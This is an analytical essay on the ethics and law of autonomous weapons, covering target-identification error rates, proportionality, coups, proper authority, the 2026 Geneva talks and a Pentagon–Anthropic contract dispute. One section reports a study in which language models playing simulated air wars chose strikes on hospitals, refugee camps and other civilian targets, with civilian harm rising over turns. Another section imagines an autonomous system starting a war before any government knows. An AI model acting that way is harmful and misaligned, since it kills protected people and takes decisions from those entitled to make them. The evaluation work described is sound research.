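Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier, and he supports this with a case from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. In the case, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them. Human Rights Watch thinks a soldier would recognise the game, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

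Heller replies that machines are good at telling a toy from a rifle. He accepts that a person is better at recognising play when the toys are realistic. But he asks us to imagine a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has recently watched a friend die and is surrounded by gunfire. The recruit may be able in principle to understand the mother's fear and still shoot the children.

Heller cites many experiments that make it plausible that machines would select targets more lawfully than soldiers. In one, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Anxious officers chose wrongly almost 20 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as calmer ones. American military cadets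 mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Aim also suffers in combat. When the US Army tested 2,000 soldiers in a simulation, a quarter could not hit 23 out of 40 targets.

Training might help, but Heller reports that research for the American and Canadian armed forces found no reliable way to remove such biases, especially when people have to decide quickly. Warning people about a bias, for example, does not consistently reduce it.

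Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50 per cent for Afghanistan alone. If either is roughly right, a machine's lack of anger matters less than whether it can identify people correctly.

Past disasters only partly support Heller's case. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending. A machine acting on that data might not have fired. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of that make at that location, and the operators disregarded signs that this was the wrong car. An autonomous weapon programmed to find that type of car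 there might well have attacked it too.

This second type of error is a problem for Heller's proposal. He thinks human supervision during battle is unreliable, partly because the better a machine performs, the more operators trust it and the less they check it. He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people confirm before a mission that the targets are lawful and that the weapon can find them at least as well as soldiers could. Like the programmers MacIntosh describes, these people have more time to think than anyone in combat. But the false expectation about the car also came before the attack, and it would still have been false if a calm person had entered it into a machine.

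Heller's evidence about machines is also weaker than his evidence about people. He has measurements of how badly people perform under stress, but for machines he relies mostly on their performance in easier conditions and on the expectation that they will improve. The experiments show that soldiers set a lower standard than critics suppose, but not that a weapon has met it.

### Where battle differs from the test

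Heller mentions a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. He takes this as a sign that machines can recognise uniforms. But a clear photograph of a jacket is not much like an image of a muddy soldier taken from above through smoke. A weapon that passes its tests in one country's desert may do worse in another country's towns, and its makers may not discover this until it has attacked someone.

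The training data, like police records, can also misrepresent people. If footage of one ethnic group comes mainly from battles and footage of another mainly from markets, a system may learn to associate the first group's clothing with fighting. People usually have to label the footage, and labellers with the American cadets' prejudice could teach the system to mistake tools for guns.

Enemies will try to deceive the weapons. Fighters already pretend to be civilians or to surrender, and Heller points out that these tricks would have died out if people could see through them. He is right that a machine need only do as well as a soldier. Unlike with a human enemy, however, an army can try disguises on a captured weapon until one works, and then use that disguise against every weapon of the same model.

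Heller thinks critics exaggerate how much the law depends on judging intentions. Soldiers in uniform are lawful targets whatever they intend, and surrender depends on outward signs. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, aircrews waggle their wings, and ships lower their flags. A machine could learn these few signs. But the law also protects people who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and they may be unable to give any sign. A man lying still beside his rifle may be unconscious or waiting in ambush. Civilians who take part in fighting lose their protection only while they do so, and Heller concedes that judging this sometimes requires an understanding of intentions that machines lack.

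He makes a similar concession about proportionality. A machine can estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, but applying the rule also requires judging how much the attack would achieve and whether the deaths would be excessive in comparison. There is no common unit for comparing a town's water supply with a tank and its four crew members. Heller answers that soldiers are no better at this, and that many military lawyers doubt whether anyone can apply the rule properly.

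That answer works less well for weighing civilian lives against military gain than it does for identifying combatants. A person is either a combatant or not, so we can count the mistakes that soldiers and machines make. When there is no agreed answer about how much loss of civilian life a military gain justifies, we cannot show that either judges better, and someone still has to decide.

Armies sometimes use numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to leaked documents and testimony, American forces needed approval from the defence secretary or the president for any strike that they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. A machine could easily apply such a threshold. But the threshold only determined who had to make the judgement, and a strike expected to kill 29 civilians could still be unlawful if it achieved little.

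### One combatant in a hundred

Where combatants are rare, even an accurate system can select mostly civilians, just as a police robot could select mostly innocent people where offenders are rare. If 100 of a district's 10,000 people are combatants, a system that finds 99 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians would select 99 combatants and 198 civilians.

| | People | Flagged |
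|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 100 | 99 |
| Civilians | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 297 |

Two thirds of the people the system flags are civilians. International law requires armies to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, so they could not lawfully attack everyone the system flags. For nine in ten flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 11 people, or about 0.11 per cent of the civilians, instead of 2 per cent.

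The same arithmetic applies to soldiers. If they examined all 10,000 people, found 80 per cent of the combatants and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the civilians, they would pick out 80 combatants and 495 civilians, a much worse result than the machine's. But a patrol does not normally examine a whole district. If it considered only 100 people near the site of an ambush, and 60 of them were combatants, the same error rates would lead it to pick out 48 combatants and 2 civilians. The soldiers are worse than the machine at judging each person, but they wrongly suspect far fewer civilians because they had a reason to look at these people. Automation makes it easy to examine everyone, which could do more harm than its better accuracy prevents.

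An army could check each flag with a second system of equal accuracy. If the two systems' errors were independent, about 98 combatants and only 4 civilians would remain flagged. But if half of the 198 civilians were herders with rifles, and the second system flagged all of them too, about 101 civilians would remain flagged along with the 98 combatants. A second check may therefore remove far fewer civilians if both systems learned from the same footage.

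Now suppose that 2,000 of the civilians belong to a minority, and the system wrongly flags 4 per cent of them, twice the rate for everyone else. It flags 80 civilians from the minority and 158 of the other 7,900, or 238 altogether. The minority makes up a fifth of the civilians but a third of those wrongly flagged, because the system's errors are systematically biased against it.

A commander could easily miss that the system is twice as likely to flag a civilian from the minority as one from outside it. If all 100 combatants come from the minority, the system flags 179 of its members, of whom 99, or 55 per cent, are combatants. It also flags 158 other people, none of whom is a combatant. Judged by the share of flags that are correct, the system works best on the minority, so the commander might sensibly ignore all flags outside it. This would spare 158 civilians, but every remaining mistake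 would fall on the minority.

### Language models in a simulated war

Identifying targets is only part of choosing them lawfully. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models would choose unlawful targets when they knew exactly what the targets were. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, five each on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces, and attacking them is sometimes lawful.

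Each of three models ran 30 simulations, ten set in each of three regions.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The six countries could make up to 252 choices in a simulation. If they had made all 252 at random, they would have attacked about 42 civilian targets. The models therefore mostly avoided such targets, but they still attacked some. Better cameras would not have helped, because each target was clearly labelled on the list.

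Strikes in the simulated wars also became deadlier for civilians over time. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected deaths per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing one decision at a time could miss this increase. Drinkall mentions a test of this kind by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful orders and measured how often they refused.

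Drinkall tested for regional bias by changing only the setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Few differences were statistically significant. One exception was that Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. Ten simulations for each model in each region are too few to rule out smaller biases.

No human officers played the same game, so the results cannot show whether models choose targets less lawfully than people. Drinkall also acknowledges that the list of options, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged violence. The three models date from 2024 and 2025 and behaved quite differently from one another, and newer ones may differ just as much. The test is more useful as a warning that armies need to examine each model before using it, both in single decisions and over a whole campaign.

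The Pentagon is already buying software to help with targeting. Drinkall lists a May 2024 contract for the software company Palantir to expand the Maven Smart System, which helps American commanders detect threats and choose targets, and July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems to assist with planning and targeting. The contracts don't show how often a model's suggestion has led to an attack, or how often the suggestion was wrong.

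### Wood's argument from necessity

Wood grants Arkin nearly everything and draws a different conclusion. Suppose machines do identify people better, aim better and take risks that no soldier should have to take. Then, he argues, armies should not let them kill:

1. It is wrong to kill an enemy if disabling him would serve the military purpose equally well.
2. A machine that aims very accurately and has no life to defend can move closer, wait, and disable an enemy where a soldier would have to kill.
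3. So killing by such a machine would usually be unnecessary.
4. The law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so armies should not design these machines to kill.

Wood suggests that a robot could shoot at the legs or break the enemy's rifle. He supports the legal part of his argument with an 1868 declaration that banned exploding bullets on the ground that disabling enemy soldiers is enough for victory. The case for making a machine lethal weakens as the machine becomes more capable. If defenders of autonomous weapons reply that real machines are not so capable, they give up much of their reason for preferring machines to soldiers.

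This dilemma can be avoided, because recognising a combatant and disabling him safely are different skills. A machine might be better than a soldier at telling a rifle from a broom and still be unable to hit a running man's leg without endangering the people behind him. A wounded man may also keep shooting, and if the machine is guarding a village, he could kill villagers even though the machine has no life of its own to defend. The weapon may also be a torpedo or an anti-tank missile, which cannot destroy its target and reliably spare the crew.

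Wood accepts that the objection fails wherever lethal machines are more effective, provided that the extra harm serves a military purpose and is not excessive. He puts the burden of proof on governments, because a 1977 treaty requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. His legal argument is still doubtful. The 1868 declaration condemned weapons that make death inevitable, and a robot firing ordinary bullets at the chest makes death no more inevitable than a soldier doing the same. The moral argument is stronger, since it does not depend on how the treaties classify a weapon.

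Wood would require the machine to get a human's permission when killing may be necessary. To keep the advantage of speed, he would let that person approve in advance whatever force the machine calculates to be appropriate, but a machine with such permission is still a lethal autonomous weapon.

Wood's objection is strongest when the machine works perfectly, unlike complaints about misidentification. But it applies equally to a remotely controlled robot, whose operator also has no need to kill in self-defence and may have time to aim at a leg. In both cases, the reason for restraint is that nobody on the robot's side is in danger. This is a good reason to limit how robots use force, but it does not count specifically against autonomous weapons.

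## Obedient forces, easier wars and the case for a ban

Even if an autonomous weapon picked out fighters more lawfully than any soldier does, it could still do great harm by changing who can hold power, how readily states go to war, and who owns such weapons. These contingent objections could justify strict rules, or perhaps a ban, even if the no-special-problem thesis were true.

### Soldiers who can refuse

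A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs people who will do it. Suppose the order has to pass through four officers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four pass it on is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, and the soldiers may still refuse. If the ruler can send the order straight to a fleet of autonomous weapons, there is nobody in between to refuse it, and a small group could rule by force without an army's consent.

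Refusals have sometimes mattered. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but the government replaced him and the army opened fire anyway. Most of Heller's sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey a doubtful order to shoot.

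Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, counts robots' obedience as an advantage. He writes that robots do not rape or intentionally commit war crimes unless someone programs them to, and that they "follow orders more closely". That is a good reason to prefer them when the orders are lawful and the danger comes from angry troops, but closer obedience makes things worse when the order itself is criminal.

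A ruler also has to find his opponents. Müller imagines a drone the size of a bird that locates one person by phone signal, then follows and kills them. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, cites the biometric data that American forces in Afghanistan collected on more than 1.1 million people between 2004 and 2011, equivalent to about one in six men of fighting age. A government with similar records on its own citizens could send machines after named dissidents without having to fire on a crowd.

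No government has yet kept itself in power this way. One reason to doubt that one could is that machines need people to arm, fuel and repair them, and those people could refuse too. But a technician who loads a drone may not know whom it will attack, and the ruler would need far fewer technicians than soldiers.

A more ambitious reply is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Engineers might program a weapon to reject any command to fire on unarmed people, whoever gave it, and the weapon might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the software can delete that rule far more quickly than anyone could overcome the scruples of 10,000 soldiers. A country could require a court as well as the defence ministry to approve every change to the code. This would help as long as the court stayed independent, but a coup puts that independence at risk early on.

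Identical machines would also either all obey an order or all refuse it. If they wrongly classified an order as unlawful during an invasion, the country might have no defence. Soldiers disagree with one another, so some may resist a bad order, and they will rarely all refuse a good one.

This objection separates autonomous weapons from remotely controlled ones better than most do, because a ruler with 1,000 piloted drones still needs hundreds of willing operators. But it depends on how the autonomous weapons are designed. A machine that attacked only what its users could rightly attack would not fire on the crowd. The person ordering the weapons may not want such a machine, however, and better engineering will not change that.

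### Wars that cost the attacker less

Governments that expect to lose soldiers have a political reason to avoid war. If machines replace the soldiers, leaders have less to explain to voters and may use force sooner. Müller accepts much of this argument. He thinks autonomous weapons would lower the political hurdle to using force, especially in attacks short of war, and would make it easier to keep a small war going for years. Horowitz notes that people raised similar fears about artillery and air power, and now worry that drones make war too easy for leaders.

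In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen gives two replies to the objection that safer wars make leaders readier to fight. The first is that the objection applies equally to remotely controlled drones and to anything else that makes fighting safer. The second is that the size of this effect is an empirical question, and critics would have to show that autonomy differs from earlier technologies.

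The first reply is convincing about deaths, because a drone pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as a soldier can be. It is less convincing about trauma and guilt. Riesen defends the weapons because they would spare soldiers these burdens as well as death, and if those burdens restrain governments at all, removing them removes some of the restraint. His second reply is right, but it leaves both sides without a measurement.

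Machines can also make it easier to stay out of a war. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate when the aircraft had carried no crew. A single case involving a remotely controlled aircraft proves little about autonomous weapons, but it shows that replacing people with machines need not always make war more likely.

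Müller thinks the danger is temporary. Any weapon that works at a distance makes its first users safer, he argues, but the risk of war falls again once the other side has it too. This may not hold for robots. If both sides send machines, neither may be risking its own people, unless the enemy's machines can get past the front line. The opponent is also often an armed group that will not acquire the same weapons.

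Even a lasting increase in wars might be worth accepting if each war killed far fewer people. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance per decade of fighting a war that would kill 50,000 people, which makes the expected number of deaths 5,000. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in such a war to 30,000 and the chance of war stays the same, the expected number falls to 3,000. If the chance of war rises above about 17 per cent, the weapons cause more deaths than they prevent. Müller also weighs how much less bad wars become against how much more likely they become. He guesses that the balance is favourable, partly because he sees little difference between autonomous and remotely controlled weapons. But if the difference is that small, autonomy also saves few soldiers' lives that remote control would not.

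Heather Roff, whose 2015 argument Phillips sets out, also counts the harms that follow a war. States may go to war only if the harm they foresee is not out of proportion to the good they are defending, and Roff thinks that even a state under attack will fail this test if it plans to use autonomous weapons. She argues that the weapons would embitter the enemy, making peace harder to reach, and start an arms race that would make later wars more likely.

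Phillips answers that any imbalance in war breeds resentment, and that a state with a just cause need not weigh its opponent's feelings so heavily. Against the second point, he cites MacIntosh's view that leaders rush into wars because they fail to picture the consequences or lack policy constraints, not because a weapon is available. The rules already forbid war when diplomacy would work, and Phillips expects the states able to build these weapons to be large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight.

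This is too hopeful. Pointing to the rule about diplomacy does not answer the objection that easier wars weaken the motive to obey it. Voters also oversee wars partly by noticing when soldiers die, and Müller's list of the states likely to acquire the weapons first includes China and Russia alongside the United States. Phillips is more convincing about resentment, since Roff's evidence comes from American drone strikes, and people may have resented the strikes more than the type of aircraft.

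### Who went to war?

A commander may use an autonomous weapon in a war that people have already begun. Phillips is more troubled by a system that a state switches on in peacetime and leaves to decide whom, when and where to fight.

Phillips describes the best case he can think of. The system monitors armed groups around the world, detects a real and imminent threat that diplomacy cannot stop, and attacks. It captures some people, kills only those it must, and keeps civilian deaths as low as possible. It notifies the armed forces, but acts too fast for anyone to change its course. Phillips then asks who went to war. Just war theory requires a proper authority, usually a state that represents its citizens, to make the decision to go to war, but here the government knew nothing until the fighting had started.

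The obvious reply is that the state authorised the machine beforehand. International law already treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own, sometimes even when they exceed their instructions. Phillips thinks defenders such as MacIntosh cannot rely on this reply, because they imagine machines that enforce the law impartially, in the name of justice rather than any nation's political will. But a defender need not share MacIntosh's ideal. If a parliament voted to let a system destroy incoming missiles, it would be clear who had authorised the defence. The reply fails only when the permission is very broad, since a vote to "neutralise threats" is hardly a decision to fight a particular group in a particular country.

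Another way to avoid the problem is to drop the requirement. If a war is just in every other respect, perhaps it does not matter who starts it. Phillips finds it hard to imagine a sufficiently competent machine starting the Iraq War, but that depends on the machine's information. The case for invading Iraq relied on faulty intelligence about its weapons, and a machine that received the same reports might have found the same threat.

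Phillips also gives a reason to keep the requirement, drawn from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji. Both the people in whose name a state fights and the people the war is meant to help should be able to veto it. If Kuwaitis had opposed the 1991 Gulf War, for example, that would have been a good sign that the war was unjust. Citizens rarely get a vote before a government retaliates, but they and their representatives can object while the forces gather, and can demand that the troops come home. Phillips's system leaves them no time to object beforehand and no way to demand a withdrawal.

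He considers the conflict with proper authority to be one of principle, and it arises even if every target is the right one. People can cause the same conflict, because a general who attacked a foreign militia on her own initiative would also lack authority. The remedy is to forbid this use of the weapons and to keep a way of recalling them. Such a rule would also reduce the danger, raised by Horowitz, that several countries' systems might react to one another in ways nobody predicted, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. One side's patrol drone might mistake a turn for an attack and fire, and the other side's might fire back before officials in either government knew what had happened.

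### Weapons in other hands

Even Müller, the most optimistic of these writers, says that the consequences "would certainly be bad" if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain. Armies buy weapons under rules about testing and lawful targets, which a gang that captures or copies a weapon can ignore. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that armed groups may acquire or modify weapons that target people, and that police may start using them. By 2016, according to Horowitz, more than ninety militaries and armed groups already had drones, though fewer than a dozen had armed ones.

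A treaty would not bind gangs, but it could reduce the number of factories making weapons they might steal. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper by the ICRC, takes as its model a 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. The precedent is encouraging but not close, because few people wanted blinding lasers for any other purpose, whereas the cameras, motors and recognition software in an autonomous drone all have peaceful uses. A ban would probably slow the spread of well-made military models more than that of home-made ones.

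### From moral positions to laws

A moral view about machine killing does not by itself determine what the law should be. Someone who sees no special moral problem with it might still support a ban, for example because a more flexible rule would be too easy to abuse.

Sparrow supports a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons because he thinks that sending a robot to kill people treats them with contempt. Better engineering would not weaken this objection. Müller argues that states should not ban the weapons. In his view, they pose no substantial problem for the laws of war or for responsibility, so only their overall consequences matter, and these are probably good.

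Müller does want strict regulation. Binding international standards would specify how reliably a weapon must distinguish combatants from civilians and respect proportionality, and national authorities would enforce them. Making or distributing a weapon that didn't meet the standards would be a war crime. He also wants armies to keep the weapons' digital records, which he thinks would make crimes easier to prove than they are now.

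In arguing against a ban, Müller too quickly applies a conclusion about the weapons as a group to each type. Anti-tank weapons might do more good than harm while weapons that hunt people do more harm than good, and the law could then permit the first and ban the second. Müller also objects that it is hard to define what a ban would cover because autonomy is a matter of degree. His own standards have the same problem, since regulators would have to decide which weapons need a licence. Inspectors would struggle to enforce either a ban or his standards if a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one.

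Müller and Simpson defend a more demanding duty to regulate. They propose a risk condition and argue that governments may license only weapons that meet it. If no weapon of a certain type could meet the condition, licensing would amount to banning that type. "Regulate; don't ban" is therefore closer to a partial ban than it sounds.

Riesen opposes a ban for now because it would give up the chance of large moral gains. He holds that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary moral, psychological or lethal risk, and that machines which obey the laws of war as well as piloted drones do would reduce all three. He also sees a gain in spreading blame for mistakes among designers, testers and regulators instead of placing it on one young soldier. He compares blame to pain, arguing that it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100. But people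 who expect only a hundredth of the blame may take less care. His argument supports continued research and is compatible with forbidding armies to use the weapons until they pass the tests.

The ICRC takes a middle position. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others only under human supervision, where no civilians are present, and within limits on their targets, area and time of operation. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus would be excluded because, although it is a lawful target while it carries troops, it may be full of commuters again by the time the weapon strikes.

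Dignity cannot be the whole basis for drawing the line at weapons aimed at people. A machine that destroys a tank kills the crew without any human having chosen them, and anyone who thinks death by algorithm is degrading should object to that as well. The line makes better sense as a response to contingent objections. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A ban on such weapons would also cover the ones most useful to a ruler against his own citizens. The ICRC's wording forbids developing these weapons as well as using them, which matters for protecting citizens because the UN convention on conventional weapons does not apply to riots and similar disturbances.

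### Geneva, November 2026

States came close to negotiating such rules in 2026. According to a UN transcript, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. The ICRC had called the July draft a strong enough basis for a treaty, although the draft lacked both the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objects. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the experts heavily weakened the text before adopting it. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

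The convention's 128 member states then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened in the last hours. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. States agreed to draft an instrument by 2028 without deciding whether it will be binding.

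Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but said it could also be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

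The main powers want different things:

- The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat (November 2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.
- Russia and Israel, like the United States, opposed setting a timetable for a binding instrument, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises.
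- France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate. Britain did not back that statement.
- China told the same forum in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

The delegates also disagreed about whether an instrument should mainly clarify existing law or create new prohibitions. Müller and the supporters of a ban have a similar dispute. Müller thinks the laws of war already forbid any weapon that cannot distinguish combatants from civilians. But he wants binding technical standards, so he, like the supporters of a ban, would have reason to be dissatisfied with the Geneva result.

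### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While states argued about a treaty, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set limits by contract. It sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic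 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The courts were deciding points of law, not whether the limits were wise. The two limits are morally related because surveillance can identify a government's opponents, and autonomous weapons could attack them without soldiers who might refuse. A company that withholds its model restores some of the ability to refuse that would be lost if machines replaced soldiers.

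The government's worry is also reasonable. An army that depends on a supplier's software is in danger if the supplier can change or withdraw it during a war, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. A company could use the same influence for worse ends, or give up its limits for a large enough contract. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would come from elected representatives and apply to every supplier. Enforcing them would still require officials, judges and soldiers willing to refuse an order that broke them.
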